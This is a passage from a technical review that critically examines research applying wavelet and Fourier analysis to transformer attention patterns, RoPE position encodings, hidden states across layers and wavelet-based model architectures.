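Random numbers give nearly the same division. Attention weights are never negative, so their average is positive, and the average contributes to the constant term, which belongs to the low band. Suppose that the weights are independent random numbers, rescaled to sum to one. For a long text, the expected shares are as follows:

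| Source of the weights | Low (%) | Middle (%) | High (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, spread evenly between 0 and a maximum | 81 | 13 | 6 |
| Random, exponentially distributed | 63 | 25 | 13 |
| Pythia 12B | 60–80 | 15–25 | 5–15 |

Real attention patterns are not random, but these shares can't show that. The paper doesn't mention subtracting the average from each pattern first, which would have removed the problem. The bands are also too coarse to reveal a set of scales. In a text of 512 tokens, the low band covers periods from 8 to 512 tokens, which a wavelet transform would split into six scales.

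Frequency selectivity, which is supposed to show how sharply a head is tuned to one frequency, has a related flaw. Ruscio and colleagues divide the power at the strongest frequency by the power at all the others. For weights $a_t \ge 0$ and a window $w_t \ge 0$,

$$|X(\omega)| = \Big|\sum_t w_t a_t e^{-i\omega t}\Big| \le \sum_t w_t a_t = X(0),$$

so the strongest frequency is always zero. A high value therefore indicates broad, even attention, and says nothing about tuning to a wave. Mistral 7B has the highest average of the seven models, 0.804, which Ruscio and colleagues attribute to a toolkit of specialized heads. An untrained Pythia 6.9B already reaches 0.757.

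Another of their measures is the error after transforming a pattern into wavelet coefficients and back. The errors are tiny, and Ruscio and colleagues conclude that wavelets capture the essential structure of attention. But the wavelet transform $W$ is invertible, so

$$W^{-1}(Wa) = a$$

for every signal $a$, including random noise. What remains is rounding error. For the seven models it lies between $1.16 \times 10^{-7}$ and $1.41 \times 10^{-7}$, about the precision of 32-bit arithmetic. Pythia 12B has an error of $1.26 \times 10^{-7}$ in one table and 0.00009 in another, a 700-fold difference that must come from the computation, since the model is the same. A useful test would keep only a few coefficients and compare the error with that of an equal number of Fourier coefficients.

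Ruscio and colleagues consider the link to the uncertainty principle their most direct evidence. They compute two entropies for each head. The positional entropy $H_p$ is high when attention is spread over many tokens, and the spectral entropy $H_s$ is high when power is spread over many frequencies. For a plain DFT of $N$ weights, the principle implies

$$H_p + H_s \ge \log N.$$

This holds for any attention pattern, whether or not a trained model produced it, so a model cannot learn to obey it.

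The paper tests the principle by correlating the two entropies, and the correlation is negative in all seven models, from −0.421 to −0.737. However, the inequality sets only a minimum for the sum of the entropies. It does not fix the sign of the correlation, which depends on which attention patterns are common. A head that attends to one token has $H_p = 0$ and $H_s = \log N$, while a head that attends evenly to all tokens has $H_p = \log N$ and $H_s = 0$, which gives a negative relation. But a head that attends to 64 neighbouring tokens out of 512 has lower values of both entropies than one that attends to 128 scattered tokens, which gives a positive relation.

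A January 2025 preprint reported positive correlations and also counted them as support. The published paper's appendix labels the table for the Pythia models "Corrected" and describes the correlations as "now" negative. The paper still defines values near 1 as successful integration of position and frequency, but its results section treats negative values as confirmation of the uncertainty principle. The measure cannot test the claim if either sign counts as success.

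The most relevant observation is that some heads in Pythia 12B attend mostly to nearby tokens, while others attend to tokens throughout the text. This is plausible, but a range of widths isn't enough to make a set of wavelets, because each head computes an average with only positive weights and a wavelet also needs negative ones. Two heads could produce something like a wavelet if the model subtracted a wide average from a narrow one. Checking whether this happens requires examining the matrices that combine the heads' outputs, which Ruscio and colleagues did not do.

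### Scale sensitivity during training

Ruscio and colleagues also shortened each text to half and to a quarter of its tokens. They define scale sensitivity as one minus the cosine similarity between the wavelet coefficients before and after shortening, so a low value means the pattern hardly changed. The seven models score between 0.030 and 0.082 at half length and between 0.074 and 0.121 at a quarter.

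The wavelet transform has very little effect on this measure. Apart from effects at the ends of the text, the Daubechies-2 transform preserves dot products, so the cosine similarity of all the coefficients equals that of the attention weights. A DFT would also give this value.

If the heads learned to be scale-invariant, scale sensitivity should fall during training. In the paper's own data for Pythia 6.9B, it rises:

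| Training step | Power in the low band (%) | Frequency selectivity | Scale sensitivity at half length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.0 | 0.757 | 0.523 |
| 512 | 54.4 | 0.369 | 0.533 |
| 1,000 | 43.4 | 0.230 | 0.617 |
| 5,000 | 48.6 | 0.294 | 0.742 |
| 143,000 | 59.7 | 0.454 | 0.740 |

The low band's share is also highest before training. By these measures, the untrained network resembles the proposed wavelet system more than the trained one does. Ruscio and colleagues acknowledge that training makes the model's use of position more brittle when the length changes, yet their conclusion presents scale invariance as something RoPE models acquire.

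The last value in the table, 0.740, also conflicts with the rest of the paper, where the scale sensitivity of Pythia 6.9B is 0.062. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. If 0.740 is right, Pythia 6.9B, which uses RoPE, is more sensitive to scale than any model without RoPE in the paper's comparison.

Results across the Pythia family are also inconsistent. Ruscio and colleagues write that shortening to a quarter changes the patterns more than shortening to a half in every model, and take this as a sign of wavelet behaviour. Their table shows slight differences in the opposite direction for the three smallest models. They also describe Pythia 2.8B as being in a transitional phase of exploration because its frequency selectivity is only 0.174. The next smaller and larger models score 0.614 and 0.561, so 2.8B looks more like an unusual model than a stage in a trend.

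### The comparison with other position encodings

To show that RoPE is responsible, Ruscio and colleagues compared four models:

| Model | Position encoding, according to the paper | Scale sensitivity at half length | Frequency selectivity | Correlation of entropies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | RoPE | 0.038 | 0.728 | −0.502 |
| GPT-2 | none | 0.141 | 0.514 | −0.672 |
| BERT base | absolute | 0.507 | 0.743 | −0.606 |
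| Flan-T5 base | relative bias in attention | 0.627 | 0.704 | −0.790 |

The models differ in size, training data and training task as well as position encoding. The paper calls this comparison an ablation study, but an ablation would change only the position encoding.

The label for GPT-2 is almost certainly wrong. GPT-2 has a learned position table, where Yedidia found a helix, and the paper doesn't describe removing the table or training a version without it. The row therefore probably shows a model with absolute positions, like BERT. If so, two models with the same kind of encoding score 0.141 and 0.507, so something other than the encoding must cause much of the variation.

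Model size might also matter. Llama 3.2 3B is far larger than the other three models. Pythia 160M, which uses RoPE and is close to GPT-2 in size, scores 0.162, slightly worse than GPT-2.

Attention sinks are another possible explanation. Suppose we shorten a text from 512 tokens to 256 and fill the missing places with zeros. A head that spreads its attention evenly over all tokens has a scale sensitivity of 0.29. If it gives a tenth of its attention to the first token and spreads the rest evenly over the others, its sensitivity is 0.06, and with a fifth on the first token it is 0.015. A head can therefore score as well as the RoPE models just by attending to a token whose place never changes. Attention to a marker at the end of the text, like the one in BERT's inputs, would have the opposite effect, because the marker moves when the text gets shorter. Repeating the comparison without the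 special tokens would test this explanation.

Ruscio and colleagues mention Attention with Linear Biases (ALiBi), the method BLOOM uses, but did not test it, which weakens their claim that a multi-scale organization is distinctive of RoPE. ALiBi subtracts a penalty from the attention score for each token of distance. In an eight-head model that Oka and colleagues examined, the penalties per token are 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/256. The penalty alone reduces the weight to about 37% after 2 tokens in the first head, 4 in the second and 256 in the last. The widths therefore double from each head to the next by design, although these heads too compute averages and not wavelets.

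### What heads do with RoPE's frequencies

Barbero and colleagues looked at the queries and keys directly. For a query and a key that are $r$ tokens apart, the attention score under RoPE is

$$s(r) = \sum_p Q_p K_p \cos(g_p r + \varphi_p),$$

where $Q_p$ and $K_p$ are the lengths of the $p$-th pair of coordinates in the query and the key, $\varphi_p$ is the angle between them before the rotation, and $g_p$ is the speed of rotation. The speeds run from 1 radian per token down to about 1/10,000. RoPE therefore contributes waves over distance, each of which extends across the whole text. Training determines the strength and phase of each wave through the queries and keys.

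The product $Q_pK_p$ is the most that pair $p$ can add to a score. In Gemma 7B, which has 128 pairs per head, Barbero and colleagues averaged the lengths over ten quotations from Shakespeare. In every layer, the slowest pairs were the longest on average. Fast pairs made a noticeable contribution mainly in the first and last layers. The value vectors, which RoPE does not rotate, showed no such pattern, which suggests that RoPE causes it. Results for Llama 3.1 8B were similar.

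Heads that rely on the fast pairs attend by position alone, for example always to the current token or always to the one before. If a head's queries and keys match before rotation, the fastest wave is 1 at distance 0, 0.54 at distance 1 and 0.96 at distance 6, so on its own it would score the current token and one six tokens earlier almost equally. The average of the ten fastest waves is also 1 at distance 0, but it is 0.73 at distance 1 and −0.20 at distance 6. Query and key vectors with larger norms magnify these differences, so the softmax can put nearly all the weight on the current token. Rotating the query by one extra step moves the peak to the previous token.

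Barbero and colleagues prove that RoPE can make such patterns as sharp as desired. A head without position encoding cannot, because repeated tokens can have identical keys and therefore identical scores. The positional heads in Gemma closely follow the construction in the proof. Global waves can thus produce local attention without any wavelets in the encoding.

Barbero and colleagues suggest that the slow pairs can instead compare the contents of two tokens wherever they are, because a slow rotation hardly changes the dot product over moderate distances. One head in Gemma combines both uses. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends to it, and the fast pairs help to pick out the position directly before the current token. Otherwise the head attends to the marker at the start of the text, apparently through a band of slow pairs.

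"Low frequency" thus has two meanings that are easy to confuse. Ruscio and colleagues use it to describe an attention pattern that varies slowly from token to token, while Barbero and colleagues use it to describe a slow rotation of queries and keys. When a head uses slow rotations to find a single marker, its attention pattern is a sharp spike, which has a flat spectrum. So we can't tell from an attention spectrum which RoPE frequencies produced it, and the large role of slow rotations in Gemma is not evidence for the low-frequency "backbone" in Pythia 12B.

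Even slow rotations cause trouble in long texts. At the standard speeds, the slowest pair makes about two full turns over 128,000 tokens, which can misalign a query and a matching key. Barbero and colleagues prove that a head with a single rotating pair cannot keep its attention on one target token in a sufficiently long text. This may be why developers of recent models use slower rotations, such as 1/500,000 of a radian per token in Llama 3.

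Barbero and colleagues then trained models with 2 billion parameters from scratch and stopped rotating some of the pairs. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better:

| Position encoding | Wikipedia | FlanV2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.859 | 6.643 |
| RoPE | 4.463 | 6.443 |
| RoPE with slower rotations (base 500,000) | 4.449 | 6.459 |
| RoPE without the slowest quarter | 4.441 | 6.442 |
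| RoPE without the fastest quarter | 4.459 | 6.468 |
| RoPE without the slowest three quarters | 4.530 | 6.511 |

Removing the slowest quarter of the rotations slightly improves the results, by about 0.5% on Wikipedia and almost nothing on FlanV2, a collection of instructions and answers. This fits the idea that these pairs carry content and do not need to rotate. Removing the fastest quarter also does little damage, even though those pairs build the positional heads. The models process at most 8,000 tokens, so the experiment does not show whether removing the slow rotations helps in much longer texts, where they should be a problem.

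### RoPE as a restricted wavelet transform

Oka and colleagues arrive at wavelets by another route. At token $m$, RoPE turns a pair of query coordinates $q_0$ and $q_1$ into

$$\begin{pmatrix}\cos m\theta & -\sin m\theta\\ \sin m\theta & \cos m\theta\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}q_0\\q_1\end{pmatrix}.$$

When $m\theta$ is 45°, every entry is 0.707 or −0.707, and the two outputs are the scaled difference and the scaled sum from the Haar transform. At other angles, Oka and colleagues call the rows "Haar-like" wavelets. The transform is restricted to a single scale because each row covers only two coordinates.

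The signal in this comparison is the list of coordinates in one query vector, not a sequence of tokens. These coordinates have no natural order. If we rearrange the coordinate pairs in the same way in the queries and keys, every attention score stays the same. A scale along this axis therefore does not correspond to a length of text. Oka and colleagues recognize that RoPE's transform does not follow token order and consider this a limitation of RoPE.

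Even the formal resemblance is loose. The weights of a wavelet should sum to zero, but at $m = 0$ the first row is 1 and 0, which copies a coordinate. Oka and colleagues address this by defining a continuous function whose average is zero and sampling it at two points that change with the token's position. The points can be chosen so freely that the construction would cover any rotation of pairs. It does not support Ruscio and colleagues' claim, which is about the weights that heads give to tokens.

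Oka and colleagues also argue that RoPE isn't a Fourier transform, because it treats each pair of coordinates separately. This is true along the coordinates, but an attention score is a sum of waves over the distance between tokens, as the formula for $s(r)$ shows.

### A position encoding made of wavelets

The encoding that Oka and colleagues propose does use wavelets along the distance between tokens. For a query at position $m$ and a key at position $n$, it defines a vector $p_{m,n}$ with one wavelet value per coordinate:

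$$\psi(u) = (1-u^2)\,e^{-u^2/2}, \qquad u = \frac{m-n-b}{a}.$$

This is the Mexican hat, also known as the Ricker wavelet. With 128 coordinates, the scale $a$ takes the eight values 1, 2, 4, …, 128 and the shift $b$ takes the values 0 to 15. The attention score becomes

$$\frac{q_m\cdot k_n + q_m\cdot p_{m,n}}{\sqrt d},$$

so the query determines how strongly each wavelet affects the score. A query with a large value in a narrow wavelet's coordinate favours a precise distance, and one with a large value in a wide wavelet's coordinate favours a broad range.

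Oka and colleagues trained 16-layer models on Wikipedia texts of 512 tokens and tested them on longer ones. The table gives the perplexity when each model reads the whole text at once:

| Position encoding | 512 tokens | 1,012 tokens | 2,512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 19.39 | 23.25 | 93.94 |
| RoPE, base 500,000 | 19.35 | 23.70 | 77.90 |
| Sine waves over distance (Transformer-XL) | 19.96 | 19.09 | 19.05 |
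| ALiBi | 19.69 | 18.71 | 18.41 |
| Ricker wavelets | 19.19 | 18.23 | 17.99 |
| Haar wavelets | 19.27 | 18.34 | 18.17 |
| Haar, one scale only | 20.49 | 51.61 | 299.26 |
| Gaussian bumps | 19.30 | 18.31 | 17.88 |
| Daubechies-2 wavelets | 20.64 | 30.30 | 130.93 |

Ricker wavelets give the best results at the training length and do far better than RoPE on longer texts. Transformer-XL also handles 2,512 tokens, however, so global waves are not always a handicap. RoPE probably fails on longer texts because they contain distances between tokens that did not occur in training. Oka and colleagues attribute the failure to RoPE's use of absolute positions, but RoPE's scores depend only on the distance between tokens.

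The wavelets avoid this problem because their values approach zero with distance. At 640 tokens, even the widest unshifted wavelet has a value of about −0.0001, so a token further away than any in training gets practically no contribution from position. The model can still attend to such a token because of its content. ALiBi penalizes tokens more the further away they are. In Oka and colleagues' attention maps, the wavelet model continued to attend to the first token and to important words far back in the text, while ALiBi's attention was confined to a window.

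Fading does not require a wavelet. A Gaussian bump $e^{-u^2}$, which is not a wavelet because it is positive everywhere, does slightly worse than the Ricker wavelet at 512 tokens and slightly better at 2,512. The number of widths matters more than the shape. When the Ricker version uses only scales 1 and 2, with more shifts instead, its perplexity at 2,512 tokens rises from 17.99 to 70.80. With only scale 128, it is 21.31. Daubechies-2, the wavelet Ruscio and colleagues chose for their analysis, extrapolates worse than RoPE, though Oka and colleagues caution that they did not tune the settings for that family. The results support a local code with many widths, but give no particular reason to prefer wavelets over bumps.

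A larger experiment provides weaker evidence than its size suggests. Oka and colleagues trained two models with the 7-billion-parameter architecture of Llama 2, one with RoPE and one with wavelets, and tested them on computer code. The wavelet model had a perplexity of 9.00 on texts of 4,096 tokens and 8.60 on texts of 32,000, compared with 9.45 and 8.90 for RoPE. To save memory, however, they divided the longer texts into pieces of 4,096 tokens, the training length, so neither model had to handle a longer distance. Training lasted 30,000 steps with a batch size of 1, or about 123 million tokens, very little for models of this size. On LongBench, a set of tasks with long documents, RoPE did better on three datasets, the models were about equal on one, and wavelets did better on the rest.

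Computing the wavelet values for every pair of tokens also takes more computation than rotating queries and keys. Oka and colleagues reduced the memory needed by storing one value per distance between tokens instead of one per pair, but they expect the extra computation to remain a bottleneck. They also tried to build wavelets with several scales into RoPE, but stopped because training took more than five times as long as they had expected.

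## What have wavelets shown when applied to hidden states?

Few researchers have applied wavelets to hidden states. Ruscio and colleagues looked for wavelets in attention patterns, and Oka and colleagues built them into attention scores. The most detailed study of hidden states follows single words through the layers of trained models. Along the position axis, most work consists of new models with wavelets or similar filters built in.

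### Metaphors along the depth axis

Chakrabarti and colleagues asked whether a model processes a word differently when the word is a metaphor. They used 25 pairs of sentences that share a word, such as "The weight crushed the box" and "The news crushed her hopes". In five left-to-right models, they recorded the shared word's hidden states $x_0, x_1, \dots, x_L$, from the embedding to the output of the last layer.

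A wavelet transform needs one number per layer, so they projected the hidden states onto a single direction $v^*$. Let $\Delta_l = x_{l+1} - x_l$ be the update that one layer makes. The direction is the difference between metaphorical and literal updates, summed over all layers and pairs and scaled to length one:

$$v^* \propto \sum_{k=1}^{25}\sum_{l=0}^{L-1}\big(\Delta_l^{\mathrm{met},k}-\Delta_l^{\mathrm{lit},k}\big).$$

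The updates to a word sum to $x_L - x_0$, and the two words in a pair start from nearly the same embedding. So $v^*$ is close to the average difference between the two words' last hidden states, and the layers in between have no separate influence on it.

The signal $s(l) = v^* \cdot x_l$ has $L+1$ values. Chakrabarti's team joined them with straight lines and computed the continuous wavelet transform $W(a,b)$ with a real Morlet wavelet, for each layer position $b$ and each whole-number scale $a$ from 1 to $L+1$. At each position, they turned the energies at the different scales into shares and took the entropy:

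$$p_j(b)=\frac{W(a_j,b)^2}{\sum_i W(a_i,b)^2},\qquad H(b)=-\sum_j p_j(b)\log p_j(b).$$

This is the conditional scale entropy. It is zero if all the energy at a position lies at one scale and highest if every scale has the same energy. The table shows where metaphors had significantly higher values than literal uses:

| Model | Parameters | Layers | Positions with higher entropy | Relative depth (%) |
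|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 124 million | 12 | 2–8 | 17–67 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 355 million | 24 | 5–13 | 21–54 |
| GPT-2 Large | 774 million | 36 | 0–12 | 0–33 |
| Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | 32 | 5–11 | 16–34 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 20 billion | 24 | 0–13 | 0–54 |

The p-value, corrected for the number of positions, is 0.007 for GPT-2 Medium and below 0.001 for the other models. But the effect is small. In GPT-2 Medium, the entropy ranges from 2.2 to 3.1 across positions, and metaphor raises it by an average of 0.017 between positions 5 and 13. This increases the effective number of scales by less than 2%.

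Chakrabarti and colleagues also tried several other measures, which were less stable. For example, the entropy of the update energies was lower for metaphors than for literal sentences when they used 10 pairs, but higher when they used 25. Trying several measures makes a chance finding more likely, though chance alone is unlikely to produce such low p-values in four models. A greater concern is that all five models processed the same 25 pairs, so an unintended difference between the metaphorical and literal sentences could affect every result.

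### What the entropy measures

Chakrabarti and colleagues prove two theorems and write that together they make the measure independent of the size of the updates, but only one part of the first theorem concerns size. If we multiply all the updates by the same constant, every wavelet coefficient changes by the same factor, which cancels out of the shares. The second theorem compares two distributions of energy over the scales. If, for every $k$, the $k$ largest shares of the first add up to no more than the $k$ largest shares of the second, then the first has the higher entropy, unless the two contain the same shares in a different order. This is a general property of entropy and doesn't depend on wavelets.

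A larger update in a single layer can raise the entropy without any broader coordination between layers. The first theorem therefore doesn't support the team's inference that a difference in entropy must reflect how layers interact, not the size of any one update. Suppose there are two updates and two scales, and the narrow wavelet responds only to the first update while the wide one responds to their sum. Updates of 1 and 1 give coefficients of 1 and 2, energy shares of 0.2 and 0.8, and an entropy of 0.50. Doubling both updates leaves the entropy unchanged, but doubling only the first gives coefficients of 2 and 3 and raises the entropy to 0.62.

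### A signal with 25 samples

The depth axis has very few samples. GPT-2 Small gives 13 values per word, and GPT-2 Large, the deepest of the five models, gives 37. A longer text adds tokens, but the number of layers in a trained model is fixed. Researchers can sample each layer twice, before attention and before the MLP. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) does this with Llama 3.1 8B and gets 64 samples, which is still a short signal.

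Most of the wavelets in the metaphor study are too wide for the signals they are applied to. Chakrabarti and colleagues stop at scale $L+1$ because it matches the length of the signal, but the scale of a Morlet wavelet is the standard deviation of its window, so the wavelet is several times as wide. In GPT-2 Medium, the widest wavelet has a scale of 25 layers. When it is centred on layer 12, its window has 89% of its peak height at both ends of the network. If we keep only coefficients whose distance from both ends is at least twice their scale, 66 of the 625 remain. At position 9, where the difference between metaphors and literal uses peaks, only 4 of the 25 scales remain.

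The entropy at position 9 therefore depends on the whole network and on the flat stretches the team adds beyond its ends. The widest wavelet's window still has 85% of its peak height at the last updates, so they affect the entropy even at this distance. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reports that in Llama 3.1 70B, layers in the second half change the residual stream much less than earlier ones, except for the last few. If the models in the metaphor study behave similarly, large changes near the output could affect the entropy at much earlier positions. So we can't conclude from the higher entropy at positions 5 to 13 that the model reinterprets the word in those layers.

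*Transformer Dynamics* (2025) reports that the coordinates of Llama 3.1 8B's residual stream grow in magnitude from layer to layer. If such a trend stops abruptly where the flat stretches begin, it forms two corners, and the wide wavelets respond to these corners even when centered far from them.

The choice of scales also affects the entropy. The narrowest wavelet has a period of about 1.26 layers, shorter than the two-layer period of the fastest alternation possible across layers, so it responds mainly to the corners where the straight lines meet. Of the 25 scales, 13 lie between 13 and 25, a range of less than a factor of two. Wavelets at neighbouring scales there are nearly identical, so the entropy counts similar widths many times. Scales spaced by equal ratios would give different entropy values.

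### Metaphors or other differences between the sentences?

A left-to-right model computes the hidden state of "crushed" from "The news crushed" or "The weight crushed", without the words that follow, "her hopes" or "the box". A difference between the two hidden states could therefore reflect the metaphor, or it could reflect that "news" is an abstract noun and "weight" a physical one.

The control for complexity has a related problem. Chakrabarti and colleagues tested ten pairs of literal sentences in which one sentence was more complex than the other, such as "The knife cut the bread" and "The surgeon cut through the multiple layers of tissue". They found no significant difference at any position. But in this example the added complexity comes after "cut", so the hidden state of "cut" cannot reflect it.

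A second control used ten sets of three sentences with the same meaning, for example "She is a lightning bolt", "She is a speeding bullet" and "She is very fast". Both metaphors had higher entropy than the literal sentence and did not differ from each other. The team attributes the higher entropy to the figurative expression. However, the two metaphors in the example end in nouns and the literal sentence ends in an adjective, so grammar could also explain the difference. A literal sentence that ends in a noun, such as "She is a fast runner", would be a better comparison.

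Chakrabarti and colleagues fitted the direction $v^*$ to the same pairs on which they tested the entropy, and kept it fixed in their significance tests. They checked that a direction fitted to 24 pairs correctly separates the remaining pair, but that check used the average projected update, not the entropy. A stricter test would swap the labels within randomly chosen pairs and refit $v^*$ each time.

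They also tested GPT-2 Medium on 200 pairs from a collection of natural English texts with labelled metaphors. With the direction from the original pairs, entropy was higher for metaphors at positions 0 to 4, outside the range they had found before. When they fitted a new direction to the natural pairs, the difference moved to positions 5 to 10, inside that range. They interpret this as independent confirmation, but the two directions are only about 15° apart, so a small change in direction was enough to move the effect by several layers. The first result is the stricter test, and it supports higher entropy for metaphors in general but not the claim about where in the network it occurs.

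The team reports effect sizes of about 0.17 standard deviations for natural metaphors and 0.34 for the original ones, and suggests that familiar metaphors require less reinterpretation. The 0.34 figure is hard to reconcile with the p-value of 0.0008 at the peak. With 25 pairs, an effect of 0.34 gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.05, and a p-value of 0.0008 would require an effect of roughly 0.7.

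### A Fourier transform across the layers

Li, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hallucination Detection*, applied a Fourier transform across a model's layers to detect hallucinations, answers that are false or lack support. Their method, HSAD, takes four vectors from each layer at the end of the generated answer: the attention output $a_j$, the residual stream after attention $r_j$, the MLP output $m_j$ and the layer's final output $h_j$. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so each coordinate has a sequence of 128 samples. HSAD computes the DFT of each sequence and keeps only the largest magnitude at a nonzero frequency. A small neural network uses these magnitudes to predict whether the answer is a hallucination.

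The table gives AUROC, another name for AUC, in percent. For each dataset, it compares HSAD with the best of ten other methods:

| Dataset | Qwen 2.5 7B, best other | Qwen 2.5 7B, HSAD | Llama 3.1 8B, best other | Llama 3.1 8B, HSAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 81.3 | 82.5 | 71.4 | 81.5 |
| TriviaQA | 73.4 | 92.1 | 80.2 | 86.7 |
| SciQ | 76.6 | 94.7 | 77.1 | 85.5 |
| NQ Open | 65.7 | 88.3 | 62.7 | 80.7 |

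These are large improvements, but HSAD has the advantage of training on labelled examples, which several of the other methods, such as perplexity, don't need. According to the Chinese version of the paper, Li and colleagues trained the network on 70% of each dataset and tested it on the rest. The labels come from an automatic score for how closely an answer resembles a reference answer, so the network may partly learn to predict that score.

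The Fourier transform may also contribute little, because the order of the samples creates a wave of its own. The residual stream is a running total, so $r_j$ and $h_j$ are often much larger than the separate outputs $a_j$ and $m_j$. The signal then alternates between small and large values, which is a wave with a period of two samples. Since $r_j = h_{j-1} + a_j$ and $h_j = r_j + m_j$, the magnitude of this wave is

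$$\Big|\sum_j \big(r_j + h_j - a_j - m_j\big)\Big| = \Big|\sum_j \big(h_{j-1} + r_j\big)\Big|.$$

The right-hand side adds up the residual stream at two points in every layer. Apart from a constant factor, it is the size of the coordinate's average over depth, which doesn't depend on the order of the layers.

Suppose a coordinate starts at 4 and two layers change it by +1, +1, −1 and +1. The signal is 1, 5, 1, 6, −1, 5, 1, 6. The wave with a period of two samples has a magnitude of 20, and no other wave except the constant exceeds 2.83, so HSAD would keep the 20. HSAD therefore mostly measures an average where the running total is large and keeps its sign. A slower wave can be stronger in a coordinate that changes sign between early and late layers.

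Li and colleagues tested whether the transform helps by replacing it with the largest value of each coordinate across the samples, which gave worse results. A comparison with the average over the layers would be more informative. They also found that detection improves as they include more layers, which averaging might explain.

Another useful comparison would be a classifier trained on one well-chosen layer, which the HSAD paper does not report. Wang (2026), in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, notes that intermediate layers have clearer signs of hallucination than the last layer. Even a good hidden-state detector may add little to what the model's output already reveals. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026), adding hidden states to a strong output-based detector raised AUROC by only about 0.4 percentage points for open-ended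 answers and 3.9 for multiple-choice ones.

### Trained models along the position axis

The evidence from wavelets along the position axis consists of little more than one figure. *Energy-Gated Attention* (2026) shows a Morlet scalogram of a trained model's layer 3 hidden states for a line from *Hamlet*, with the coefficients' magnitudes averaged over all 256 coordinates. Energy is higher at fine scales than at coarse ones, and bright vertical bands appear at words such as "question" and "nobler".

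The paper interprets these bands as important words that the model learns to amplify. But any isolated large value or sudden jump produces energy at many scales, so the bands may show only that the hidden states change sharply at those words. A scalogram of the same text from an untrained model would help show whether training produced the bands. The model also uses modified attention that amplifies some tokens, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary transformers.

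Searches of preprints found no other wavelet decomposition of a trained language model's hidden states along the position axis, though informal or unpublished work may exist. *Multiscale POD of Transformer Attention Fields* (2026) also computes scalograms, but of attention patterns rather than hidden states. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) measures how much hidden states change between consecutive generated tokens and between consecutive layers. The changes between tokens resemble the finest scale of a Haar transform, but the study does not use wavelets, so it has no coarser scales for comparison.

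Removing wavelet components from the hidden states would show whether a model relies on them. The closest existing experiment is in *Wavelet-Based Mechanistic Interpretability of Vision Transformers via Frequency-Aware Ablations*, a 2025 workshop paper that removes individual wavelet bands to see how vision transformers respond on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs. It reports that fine detail, particularly the detail Haar wavelets capture, may affect attention and how well an image can be reconstructed, but calls these findings preliminary.

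### Models with built-in filters

The remaining studies add filters to a model and train it from scratch. They can show that a filter helps a model learn, but not that ordinary models contain similar filters. A large benefit might even suggest that ordinary training doesn't produce them.

Verma and Pilanci first used causal filters that were all seven characters long. In a second version, they divided the 144 filters equally among lengths of 3, 7, 15 and 31 characters. The test loss, a measure of prediction error, was 1.04 for the ordinary model, 1.02 with filters of one length and 1.01 with four lengths. The second version also had twice as many filter weights, so its small advantage may not come from the range of lengths. A third version, in which the strength of each filter varied from token to token, learned faster still.

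Verma and Pilanci also plotted the filters that the model had learned after its first layer. Many of them resemble a sudden onset or a late burst, and few look like sine waves. This is mildly encouraging for wavelets, because training could have produced wave-shaped filters but apparently favored local changes. But a filter with three weights can hardly look like a sine wave, and even the longest covers only a few words. They did not test whether particular filters respond to specific linguistic events.

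In *Wavelet GPT*, Verma replaces half of the coordinates between layers with trailing averages over windows of 2 to 512 tokens and leaves the other half unchanged. The test used small models with ten layers and 128 coordinates. The "epochs saved" in the table are the share of the ordinary model's 25 passes through the training data that the modified model did not need to reach the same loss:

| Training data | Averaging weights | Loss, ordinary model | Loss, modified model | Epochs saved (%) |
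|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, one character per token | equal | 0.93 | 0.92 | 42 |
| Text, one character per token | learned | 0.93 | 0.91 | 48 |
| Wikipedia, GPT-2's tokens | learned | 4.11 | 4.05 | 62 |
| Musical notes | equal | 2.08 | 2.02 | 48 |
| Raw audio | equal | 1.84 | 1.70 | 85 |

Verma summarizes the gain as 40–60% faster training, which sounds more impressive than the roughly 1% improvement in loss in the first row. Loss falls slowly late in training, so even a small advantage can save many epochs. On Wikipedia, the extra computation makes each epoch take 13% longer, which reduces the saving only slightly, from 62% of the epochs to about 57% of the time. The benefit is less certain to carry over to large models, which Verma lacked the resources to train.

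Verma tested whether any kind of smoothing would work by trying exponential averages, which give less weight to older tokens. They gave a loss of 0.94, slightly worse than no smoothing. Verma attributes this to exponential averages never fully discarding earlier tokens. But the two methods also cover very different spans of text. Verma spaced the decay rates evenly between 0 and 1, so about nine tenths of the exponential averages reach back less than roughly 20 characters, while around half of the trailing averages cover 32 characters or more. The benefit of trailing averages could therefore come from having many long windows instead of from the windows' shape.

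The modified model also did better on nested arithmetic expressions, with 57.5% correct compared with 41.65% for the ordinary model. He and colleagues had suspected that smoothing harms performance on this task. Leaving half of the coordinates unsmoothed may avoid the problem by preserving information about exactly which symbol appears where. Verma illustrates the averages with an artificial example but does not examine what the slow coordinates of a trained model encode. Probes for topic and part of speech, like those of Tamkin and colleagues, could test this.

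Kiruluta, Burity and Williams (2025), in *Learnable Multi-Scale Wavelet Transformer*, go further and replace self-attention with a version of the Haar transform. For each pair of neighbouring vectors, the model computes

$$a_i = \alpha\odot x_{2i} + \beta\odot x_{2i+1}, \qquad d_i = \gamma\odot x_{2i} + \delta\odot x_{2i+1},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The four weight vectors start near the Haar values and change during training, with separate weights at each of five scales. These weights are the same for every pair of tokens, whereas attention weights depend on the tokens' content.

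On translation from English to German, the model scored 27.2 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation, compared with 27.8 for a standard transformer. It completed 1.3 to 1.5 times as many training steps in the same time. However, pairing tokens would let the decoder see the next word during training, and Kiruluta and colleagues do not explain how they prevent this. They also write that the decoder has no cross-attention, which normally gives it access to the source sentence, but describe no replacement.

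Kiruluta and colleagues' evidence for interpretability is a heat map of the wavelet coefficients for one sentence. They interpret its bands and oscillations as a sign that the model organizes information by scale. They also observe that fine-scale coefficients vary faster along the text than coarse-scale ones, but a Haar transform would usually produce this pattern from any input. They didn't compare the map with one from an untrained model or check whether its patterns match words, phrases or topics. They acknowledge that the oscillations might come from the positional encodings that the model adds to its input.

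## How do fixed bases compare with attention graphs and learned features?

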